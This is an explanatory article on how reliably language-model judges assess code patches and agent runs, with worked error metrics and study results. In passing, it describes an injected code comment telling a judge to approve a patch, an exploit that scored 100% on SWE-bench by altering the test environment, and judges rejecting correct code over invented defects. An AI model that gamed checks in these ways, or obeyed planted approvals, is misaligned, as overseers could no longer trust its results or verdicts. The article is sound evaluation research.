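# How reliable language models are as judges of code and agent work

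## What a language-model judge does and how its errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that gives a verdict or a score on another system's output. In software work, the output is often a patch, a proposed set of changes to a code repository. It can also be the work of an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step by calling tools, for example to edit files, run commands or change a flight booking. The judge assesses whether the code is correct or whether the agent completed its task. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, the earliest from 2023 and 26 of them from the first eight months of 2025.

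### Why people use language models to check code

The standard check on code is a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such programs as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and recommends using them where possible and LLM judges otherwise.

It is often impossible to check code by running tests, because nobody has written them. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on training models to verify code, reports that self-contained programs with accompanying tests are scarce even in competitive programming, and that writing them by hand at scale is impractical. He et al. add that some tasks, such as training an AI model or scraping a website, can't be tested at all. Running tests also requires a working environment for each repository, which takes work and time to set up.

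Existing tests may check too little. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four open-source maintainers to review patches written by agents from 2024 and 2025. The patches had all passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, after an adjustment for their own inconsistency, though some of those patches fell short on style rather than function. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a patch submitted for merging) to validate one specific change, so a different but valid solution may fail them.

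Human reviewers can handle all of this, but in a survey that He and colleagues cite, 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of its cost and the time and specialised knowledge it requires. Agents have made the shortage of reviewers worse. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose 91% in teams with high AI adoption. Two of the three work for a company whose product runs an AI review before every push, so they have an interest in finding such a shortage, but it is hard to dispute that more patches with the same number of reviewers means more work for each reviewer.

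### What the judge returns and what it gets to read

The simplest form of judging is to label one output as pass or fail, or as resolved or not resolved. A judge can also choose between two outputs or rank a longer list. Such comparisons are enough when the aim is to pick the best of several attempts, but the better of two patches may still be broken, and the comparison alone doesn't show this.

A numerical score keeps more information than a verdict. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a judge that reads an agent's run and answers with a single word, YES for resolved or NO for unresolved. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

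score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Anyone who needs a pass-or-fail verdict picks a cutoff and passes everything that scores above it.

Judges that give the same form of answer may see very different material. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave judges only the repository's name, the text of the issue and the patch. Shen and colleagues gave their judge the whole repository, where it could read any file, run commands and write its own tests, but withheld the official fix, the scoring tests and all messages from the agent that wrote the patch. Shum and colleagues supplied the trajectory, which is the record of an agent's run, including its messages, actions, tool results and stated reasoning. For customer-service agents, Li's judges read the company's policy and the conversation,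 including tool calls and results.

Tools seem to help language-model judges. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, a judge's agreement with the correct verdicts on Python solutions rose from below 42% to about 72% once it could run code. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its reviewer was more thorough and more precise when it had access to the whole repository and could run code.

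Extra text is less certain to help a judge. A trajectory usually ends with a self-report, the agent's statement of what it did and whether it succeeded. In the standard example, from Anthropic's guide, an agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A judge that reads the closing message but not the database must rely on the agent's claim.

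### Ways of going wrong

A judge can miss an error and pass a broken patch, or it can invent an error and object to something that works. In an early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and rated a model's critiques on whether they caught the inserted bug, and separately on whether they contained hallucinated bugs or nitpicks. The separate ratings matter because a long critique that covers many points tends to score well on catching bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on code review hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar tradeoff with GPT-5. When told to output every possible issue, the model finds more real bugs but also reports many false ones, and when told to report only serious bugs, it reports fewer false ones but misses more real ones.

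Other failures concern the reason for a verdict:

- A framing effect is a change of verdict that comes from how an output is presented while the output itself stays the same. An earlier version of the review by He and colleagues names position bias (a preference for an answer because of where it stands in the prompt), verbosity bias (a preference for length) and egocentric bias (a preference for AI-written code over human-written code).
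- Sycophancy is agreement with a claim because someone made it, against or without evidence. The claim might be a line in the pull request that all edge cases are covered.
- Obedience to the material happens when the code or the trajectory contains text addressed to the judge, such as a comment with the instruction to approve the patch, and the judge follows it as if it came from its operator.

Each of these leads to a missed error, an invented error or a lucky hit, so a plain error count includes its effects without identifying it as the cause. The count can even stay the same. Suppose a flattering comment makes the judge pass three correct patches and three wrong ones that it would otherwise have rejected. The comment has changed six verdicts, but the total number of errors is unchanged. To find such a cause, one has to keep the output fixed, change only the presentation or the claim, and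 compare the verdicts.

A judge can also reach a correct verdict for a false reason, as when it rejects a broken patch over a defect it made up. Sometimes it gives no usable verdict. Anthropic advises explicitly allowing the judge to give an answer such as "Unknown" when it lacks information. Anyone counting errors then needs a rule for answers without a usable verdict. Shen and colleagues treat a malformed answer as "not accepted", so it counts as an error only when the patch is correct.

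### One hundred patches

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. These correct or wrong labels are the reference labels used to score the judge. In practice they come from tests, a database state or human experts, and can be wrong themselves. The judge passes 54 of the correct patches and 20 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
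| Correct patches | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong patches | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes, which here is 20 of 40, or 50%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it fails, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, so neither depends on how many correct and wrong patches are in the batch.

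The first column gives a different quantity. Of the 74 patches that passed, 54 (73%) are correct. This is the share of correct patches a team gets if it accepts everything the judge passes, and it depends on how many patches in the batch are correct. If only 20 of 100 patches are correct, a judge with the same two error rates passes 18 correct patches and 40 wrong ones, so 31% of the passed patches are correct. If 90 are correct, the share is 94%.

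The Youden index combines the two error rates into one number by subtracting the acceptance rate on wrong outputs from the acceptance rate on correct ones. Here it is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A perfect judge scores 1, while a judge that accepts everything or flips a coin scores 0 because it accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate on correct outputs and the rejection rate on wrong ones, which here is (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70. It carries the same information as the Youden index, since it always equals (Youden index + 1) / 2.

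The index also governs what happens to an agent's apparent success rate. The agent's true rate is 60%, but the judge reports 74%, since the 20 broken patches it let through outweigh the six good ones it turned away. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write the relation out in general. With *p* for the true success rate and *q* for the judged one:

*q* = false acceptance rate + Youden index × *p*

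In the example, *q* = 0.5 + 0.4*p*. An agent that never writes a correct patch would still score 50%, and a flawless one would score 90%. A ten-point improvement, from 60% to 70%, would appear as a four-point one, from 74% to 78%. These figures assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every agent. Li tested that assumption on real agents and found that it did not hold.

These figures are imprecise when the batch is small. With 40 wrong patches, a false acceptance rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 65%. Adding correct patches would not narrow that interval, because the rate is calculated only from the wrong ones.

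### What overall accuracy hides

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the number people tend to quote first. In the example it is 54 + 20 = 74 out of 100. (It coincides with the judged success rate only because the judge passes exactly half of the wrong patches.)

A much stricter judge might pass 34 of the correct patches and none of the wrong ones. It is right on 34 + 40 = 74 patches, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish it from the first judge, but its false acceptance rate is zero and its false rejection rate is 43%. The strict judge is far safer as a gate in front of a payment system, but it would infuriate developers as a reviewer of routine changes.

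A judge can also get high accuracy by guessing the more common class. If 90 of 100 patches are correct, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time. The judge from the example catches half of the broken patches, but its accuracy is lower, at 86%.

The F1 score, a common alternative, doesn't fix this. It combines the share of passed patches that are correct with the share of correct patches that pass, and leaves out the wrong patches that the judge rightly failed. In the original batch of 60 correct and 40 wrong patches, a judge that passes everything gets an F1 of 0.75, while the strict judge gets 0.72.

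Collot and colleagues report a real case of the same kind. Two judges at Meta checked 1,000 responses for policy violations, which made up 8.3% of the set. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and a higher F1, even though it missed more violations. The first had a higher Youden index (0.61 against 0.49). The data are proprietary, but readers can recompute these figures from the published counts.

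A simulation of 100,000 scenarios tested which metric is best for choosing, from three judges, the one that ranks five models most correctly. Balanced accuracy identified that judge 75% of the time, accuracy 68% and F1 62%. The simulated judges had random error rates that stayed the same for every model, which is the setting where the Youden index should do well.

Youden's index weighs both errors equally, so it can hide differences that matter for other purposes. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated test suites, which can be scored in the same way. The configuration that detected the most wrong patches caught 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Its Youden index is 0.39, almost the same as the invented judge's, but with the two error rates reversed. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), loosening tests written by one language model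 cut false rejections by 34.0 percentage points and raised false acceptances by 16.2. Balanced accuracy rose by 8.9 points, half the difference. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm a false acceptance does, so both error rates should be reported alongside any summary score.

### Scores, cutoffs and AUROC

If a judge returns scores, its false acceptance rate depends on the cutoff. Suppose the judge from the example sorts its patches into three score bands.

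| Score | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 4 |
| Middle | 18 | 16 |
| Low | 6 | 20 |

Accepting patches in both the high and middle bands gives the same verdicts as before. Accepting only those in the high band lets through 36 correct patches and 4 wrong ones. The false acceptance rate drops to 10%, the false rejection rate rises to 40%, and the Youden index rises to 0.5, but accuracy falls from 74% to 72%. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff with the highest Youden index on labelled examples kept separate from the final evaluation set, since a cutoff tuned on the evaluation set will look better than it is.

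AUROC measures how well the judge's scores separate two classes, here correct and wrong patches, without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that a random correct patch scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The table contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and a wrong patch. The correct patch has the higher score in 1,656 of them and the same score in 552, so the AUROC is (1,656 + 276) / 2,400, or about 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

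AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct. Checking calibration requires collecting the outputs that scored around 0.9 and counting how many are correct.

Shum and colleagues showed that these distinctions can matter in training. They compared two judges that were nearly equal at picking the best of several attempts, improving the agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. However, the judges' AUROCs differed by 0.095, and one was three times better calibrated. When each judge supplied the reward for training an agent, the better one produced steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed. Two judges are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that best-of-several selection should not be the only check on a judge meant for training.

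### Where the verdicts count

LLM judges are now used in leaderboards, release decisions, training and code review. Leaderboards and release decisions compare agents, so the judge's errors matter there when they hide or reverse a difference between two agents. In training, the judge's score becomes the reward, and an agent can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly passes. In code review, each verdict decides whether a patch is accepted, so the judge from the example would let 20 broken patches into the codebase and send six good ones back to their author.

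## Choosing the reference that the judge is scored against

A judge's measured error rates depend on the reference labels as well as on the judge. If the tests mistakenly fail six of the correct patches in the earlier batch of 60 correct and 40 wrong, a perfect judge still accepts all 60. Six of those are labeled wrong, so its measured false acceptance rate is 6 of 46, or 13%. If the agent improves to 90 correct patches and the tests still fail one correct patch in ten, the same judge's rate rises to 9 of 19, or 47%. Label errors alone make the judge look worse as the agent improves.

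Four kinds of reference are in common use for code and agent work.

| Reference | What it observes | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution tests | How the code behaves on chosen inputs | Untested behaviour, code quality, valid solutions that differ from the expected one | Tests and a working environment for every task, then little per run |
| Final database state | The records the agent leaves behind | The order of steps, missing permissions, most of what the agent told the user | A simulated environment and a correct end state for every task |
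| Expert labels | Whatever the expert can see and thinks to check | Hidden state and overlooked details | Skilled time for every output of every new agent |
| Planted faults | Whether the judge notices a known error | Mistakes unlike the planted ones | Little per fault, given code that works |

### Execution tests

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, to catch damage to existing functions. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) reports that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the original problems for tests that could reject valid solutions.

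Many such tests survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked functions that the problem description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

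In one problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls its function something else fails with an import error. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are also flawed. METR's result is less worrying. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. METR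 also counted only issues where the tests had rejected an actual valid patch, whereas OpenAI counted any problem whose tests would reject some valid solution.

Tests also err in the other direction, by accepting wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found such tests in 26 of the 500 problems, and an exploit that scored 100% without solving any tasks. The exploit worked because the patch could modify the environment in which the tests ran. OpenAI had recommended a larger benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks there are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that check too little, while a review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%.

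A model can also pass a problem's tests by recalling its training data. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff had considered almost impossible. On one problem, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, and that appeared in the release notes of a later version of the software. Judges may also have seen the official fixes in training, as Li notes, so their accuracy on public problems may not carry over to private code.

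People who write new tests to label patches usually check that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the official fix. *SWEPatchTest* shows that tests can meet this condition and still mislabel many other patches. The configuration with the best overall result wrote tests that met the condition on 59.29% of tasks, but its tests met it and labeled every other patch correctly on only 9.21%. For one issue in the Caddy web server, its tests met the condition but accepted only 49.1% of the correct patches and rejected only 66.2% of the wrong ones.

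### Final database state

The benchmark tau-bench gives a customer-service agent a company policy, tools and a simulated customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and on some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

An agent can't pass this check by falsely claiming success, but it can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the right response to them is to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returns immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

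The comparison also leaves out the steps the agent took. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) audited 1,368 retail runs on the successor benchmark, tau2-bench, for violations of rules that the scoring doesn't explicitly check. In two runs, the final record was right and the agent received full reward, even though it had changed a customer's address without first getting confirmation.

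When the policy is ambiguous, a task may have no single correct end state. A later revision, tau3-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that two of the revised tasks depend on the same policy clause, but the expected answer permits a workaround in one and refuses it in the other. A judge that reads the clause the same way in both tasks can easily be marked wrong on one of them.

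Labels from different releases of tau2-bench aren't interchangeable either. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release changed the correct actions or the customer's instructions for some tasks but kept their identifiers. The release also added a language-model check to the scoring of retail tasks, though only 40 of them have statements to check. Scoring a judge against those labels therefore partly compares one language model with another.

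A program that applies fixed rules can still have bugs. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used a program to label policy violations in 1,980 public tau-bench runs. A second, independent implementation of the rules revealed that the program had paired some actions with the results of unrelated actions, because most runs reuse the identifiers that link actions to their results.

### Expert labels

Experts can recognise a success that nobody anticipated. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four agents that use websites for *AgentRewardBench*. Six experts who research such agents read the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and answered separate questions about success, side effects and pointless repetition.

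The benchmarks' own rule-based evaluators passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts labelled successful. Of the runs the evaluators passed, the experts labelled 83.8% successful. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the evaluator failed it because its rule accepted only the bare name.

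The success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in the collection, show how far the choice of reference can change the results.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, while both the judge and the rules scored GPT-4o lower. Someone who had only the rules would have thought they confirmed the judge's ranking. A judge's correct decision to pass an answer like the one about Acadia would also be counted as a false acceptance under the rules.

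Experts also disagree with each other. Lù and colleagues had a second person label the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and the two labellers agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. Li gives the same figure for the 84 runs in the test portion that were labelled twice, which means the labellers disagreed on nine. The 95% confidence interval for that agreement rate is roughly 81% to 94%.

Agreement can be much lower when the question leaves more room for taste. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without revealing who wrote them, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Maintainers' merge decisions are therefore a poor reference for a judge that only has to decide whether the code works. METR also asked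 for the main reason for each rejection, so rejections for broken code can be separated from those for poor style.

Expert labels also take a lot of work to extend. METR's maintainers covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 repositories, and each new agent produces patches that someone has to read.

### Planted faults

Someone who deliberately breaks working code knows the right verdict in advance. Zhang and colleagues made wrong patches by dropping one added line from the official fix, and wrong customer-service runs by removing the agent's last change to the database. A dropped line may be harmless, so their checks include a manual review of any case where the benchmark's verdict contradicts the intended label.

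Planted faults measure false acceptance for one kind of error at a time. They can't show how often that error occurs in real agents' work, and a judge that spots missing lines may still overlook a misread requirement. Planted faults can also test the other references. If a test suite or database check accepts a run with its decisive action removed, the reference is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues discard such labels.

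### A stricter judge than the reference

A reference without errors is still unsuitable if it measures something other than what the judge was asked about. Li found such a case in public tau-bench conversations from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had each attempted 155 tasks four times. On the 108 retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude on the database reward (62.0% against 71.1%). But the judge GPT-6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 24.1).

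Li traced the reversal to a rule in the written policy that forbids the agent from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke the rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, averaging 0.5 times per conversation. The rule doesn't affect the reward, but the judge's instructions covered it.

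| Condition in the judge's prompt | Does the reward check it? |
|---|---|
| The agent made every change the user asked for and was entitled to | Yes, in the final database |
| It made no incorrect or unauthorised changes | Yes, if they remain in the final database |
| It followed the policy | Only where a breach affects the final database |
| It gave the information the user asked for | Only on tasks with required text |

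Across the retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and 236 of GPT-4o's. Li's success rates imply that Claude had about 391 successful conversations and GPT-4o about 348, so the judge rejected about 90% of Claude's and 68% of GPT-4o's. It cited the rule in 31.7% of its explanations for rejecting Claude's conversations and in none of those for GPT-4o's. Without the rejections that cite the rule, Claude's rejection rate would be about 61%, below GPT-4o's, so the rule could account for the judge's higher rejection rate for Claude.

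Li looked for this explanation after the results were known and classified the judge's stated reasons by keyword, but those may not be its real reasons. Deleting the rule from the policy and rerunning the judge would test the explanation directly. The mismatch also isn't enough to explain the result by itself, since three other judges with the same prompt and policy kept Claude ahead in retail.

GPT-6 Sol was clearly wrong as a stand-in for the database reward, and a team that relied on it would have chosen the agent that completed fewer tasks. Li argues that it was not necessarily wrong if the standard is policy compliance, and the counts support this. If every breach of the rule counts as a failure, Claude succeeds in none of its conversations. GPT-4o keeps at most 57% of its retail successes, or about 35% of all its retail attempts, so it is the better agent by that standard.

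But the judge didn't apply that standard consistently. It passed about 41 of Claude's successful conversations, although all of them broke the rule, and it never cited the rule when failing GPT-4o's, so its verdicts were at best a noisy measure of compliance. Before anyone can calculate the judge's error rate, the company deploying the agent has to decide whether compliance with this rule should count.

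### Setting up a reference

The following procedure would have exposed the tau-bench mismatch before anyone compared the two agents.

1. **Write down the construct**, meaning exactly what counts as success. "The final database is correct and the customer received the requested information" is one construct, and "the agent also followed every rule in the policy" is another. If both matter, ask the judge about them separately, as Lù and colleagues did with success and side effects.
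2. **Compare the judge's prompt with the reference, condition by condition.** When a condition appears in only one of them, remove it there or add it to the other. A short program can detect a tool call and a reply in the same turn, so the reference could have included that rule. Then run the reference on a known correct solution, an empty run and a run without its decisive action, and record the benchmark release.
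3. **Have two people label a random sample independently**, with outputs from every agent under comparison. They should see neither the agent's name nor the judge's verdict. Keep their original labels when they settle disagreements, because the agreement rate has to come from those.
4. **Report the agreement alongside the judge's error rates**, together with the sample size and the number of cases left undecided. Include Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), since two people who call nearly everything a success will agree often by chance. For the 84 doubly labelled web runs, chance agreement was about 51%, so 89.3% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. A judge that matches one expert's labels on 89% of such runs is doing about as well as a second expert, and these labels can't show whether a judge with a higher score is any better.

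## Measuring how often a judge passes wrong code

Li measured how often LLM judges pass wrong patches from real agents, using test outcomes to determine which patches were wrong. The patches came from 35 public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all of which used mini-SWE-agent with different models or settings. Mini-SWE-agent is a minimal scaffold (the program that connects a model to a computer) that works only through typed commands. Li drew 250 of the benchmark's 500 issues. According to the tests, the agents resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of them.

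The judges saw little more than the issue and the patch. Li told them to pass a patch if it fixed the problem as the maintainers would expect, would pass the tests for the issue, and kept existing functions working. They wrote two to five sentences of reasoning and then a verdict, and could not leave a case undecided. Li had planned to use four judges, but an outage cut off Claude Opus 5.5, so the main results cover the other three on 8,743 patches.

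| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across agents | Median false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

If an agent wrote 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones, a judge with GPT-5 mini's median rates would pass about 52 of the correct patches and 26 of the wrong ones. A third of the accepted patches would be wrong, only slightly less than the 40% in the original batch. A judge with GPT-6 Sol's rates would pass about 47 correct patches and 16 wrong ones. A quarter of its accepted patches would be wrong, and it would reject about 13 correct ones.

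The medians also include 271 empty patches, all of which every judge rejected. These easy rejections lower the false acceptance rate for any agent that submitted empty patches, but they don't measure how well the judge reads code.

### Failures from stronger agents

The wide ranges in the table have a pattern. Judges pass the failed patches of strong agents more often than those of weak agents.

Comparing the raw rates would not establish this, because strong agents fail mostly on hard issues, where judges accept more wrong code anyway. False acceptance fell by 38 to 48 percentage points, depending on the judge, between issues that none of the other agents solved and issues that all of them solved. The drop was still 20 to 24 points after adjusting for agent and repository.

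Li therefore compared failed patches for the same issue. Suppose ten agents fail on an issue, and the judge passes agent A's patch and four of the other nine. Agent A's acceptance rate is 100% and the others' is 44%, a difference of 56 points. Averaging these differences over all the issues that agent A failed shows whether the judge is more lenient towards agent A's failures than towards those of other agents.

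Li then checked whether agents with higher success rates also had higher averages. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83 for Gemini, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, with a mean of 0.82. Failures from the stronger half of the agents had a 21-to-26-point advantage over those from the weaker half. When Li shuffled the verdicts among agents within each issue and test outcome, the correlation disappeared, so the choice of issues doesn't explain it.

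Judges also passed more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller. The stronger the agent, the worse the judges were at telling its correct patches from its wrong ones.

A follow-up used eight configurations of another scaffold, OpenHands, on the same issues with the same judges and prompt. The mean correlation was 0.94. Of the 40,320 ways to order eight agents, only four gave a correlation at least this strong in either direction. The four stronger configurations had an advantage of 18 to 28 points over the four weaker ones. Li planned this analysis after seeing the original result but before seeing the new verdicts. The follow-up makes it unlikely that the pattern was an accident of one scaffold, but the pattern may not hold on other issues.

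Both results are associations, because the submissions differ in model, release date, reasoning budget and scaffold version, and Li didn't vary any of these separately. Wrong patches from strong agents may be closer to a real fix, or they may just be better written. Testing this would require keeping the fault fixed and changing only how the patch is written. Under either explanation, a false acceptance rate measured on a team's old agent may be too low for its new one.

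### Could the tests be wrong?

SWE-bench tests reject some valid solutions, so some apparent false acceptances could be patches that the judges correctly passed and the tests wrongly failed. Li checked this by using another language model, GPT-5.5, as an adjudicator. Li gave it the issue, the candidate patch, and the maintainers' fix and tests, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. Its instructions were to count a patch as correct if it would fail the tests only because of details that the issue didn't specify.

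| Sampled patches | Adjudicator disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests, most judges passed them | 41 of 175 (23.4%) |
| Failed the tests, all judges rejected them | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |
| Passed the tests, most judges rejected them | 86 of 175 (49.1%) |
| Passed the tests, all judges passed them | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |

The 23.4% has a limited effect on the false acceptance rate. Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 failed patches, and 14 of those 60 are actually correct. Excluding those 14 lowers the false acceptance rate from 60% to 53% (46 of 86).

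Li's own correction was smaller. It weighted every patch by the estimated chance that its label was wrong, including those that the judges had rejected and those that had passed the tests. The mean false acceptance rate fell from 58.9% to 56.7% for Gemini, from 60.6% to 56.6% for GPT-5 mini and from 36.7% to 34.3% for GPT-6 Sol. The adjudicator disputed the failures of strong and weak agents about equally often, so label errors of the kind it can detect don't explain why judges pass stronger agents' failures more often.

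The false rejection rates are less certain. The adjudicator, GPT-5.5, agreed with the judges on about half of the patches that passed the tests but that most judges rejected. Either the tests missed real faults in those patches, or GPT-5.5 made the same mistaken objections as the judges. Another language model can't settle which is true. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither has labelled any yet. METR's small human review found a valid patch among the test failures for only one of 27 issues, which suggests that most of the false acceptances are real.

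There are other reasons to treat the exact rates with caution. The study is a preprint by a single author, and its code and individual verdicts are private, so outsiders can't recompute the results. GPT-6 Sol, the judge with the lowest false acceptance rate, helped substantially with the study's design, analysis and writing. The judges are also somewhat inconsistent. When they reassessed 100 of the patches, between 86 and 91 verdicts stayed the same.

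The results also apply only to judges that see little more than the patch. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports results for judges that also had access to the official fix and the tests. With a single call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 80% accuracy and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 86% on patches from one strong agent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Li's, because accuracy combines the two errors. A team reviewing new work also has no official fix to give the judge.

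### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite problem. They asked five models to judge short Python programs from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one, so the models judged equal numbers of correct and buggy programs. None of the models could run the code.

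Jin and Chen used three prompts. With the direct prompt, they asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. With the second, they also asked for an explanation. With the full prompt, they asked for a verdict, followed by an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no. On HumanEval, the longer prompts changed GPT-4o's verdicts as follows (the counts are calculated from the published error rates).

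| Prompt | Correct, passed | Correct, rejected | Buggy, passed | Buggy, rejected | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 121 | 43 | 4 | 160 | 0.71 |
| With explanation | 68 | 96 | 0 | 164 | 0.41 |
| With explanation and fix | 44 | 120 | 0 | 164 | 0.27 |

With the explanation, GPT-4o caught the last four buggy programs but rejected 53 more correct ones. With the fix as well, it rejected another 24 correct programs, and there were no buggy ones left to catch. On MBPP, switching from the direct to the full prompt raised its false rejections from 184 (35.9%) to 451 (87.9%) and reduced its false acceptances from 19 to almost none.

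Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less. Its false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and its false acceptance rate fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also became stricter under the full prompt, but adding an explanation alone had little effect on it. Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain its verdicts, passing 14.6% of buggy programs instead of 6.7% and rejecting fewer correct ones. On QuixBugs with the full prompt, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 30.0% of the buggy programs and 22.5% of the correct ones, so its Youden index was slightly below zero.

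The judges mostly justified these rejections by citing functional defects that didn't exist. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In almost half (48.2%), the judge claimed that the algorithm was wrong, often without giving an example input to show it. In another 14.1%, the judge relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. In 13.2%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where "at most" was needed, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

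A judge can correctly reject a program but misdiagnose what is wrong with it. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program under the full prompt, its explanation matched the symptom in 98.2% of cases but the type of fault in only 59.1%. The symptom is easy to match because it is often just that the program gives the wrong output. Some explanations also contradicted the verdict. In 93% of 61 such contradictions from GPT-4o, it rejected code that its explanation described as fine. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it passed the code while describing a defect. GPT-4o also classified the explanations, so these figures depend on its reading of them.

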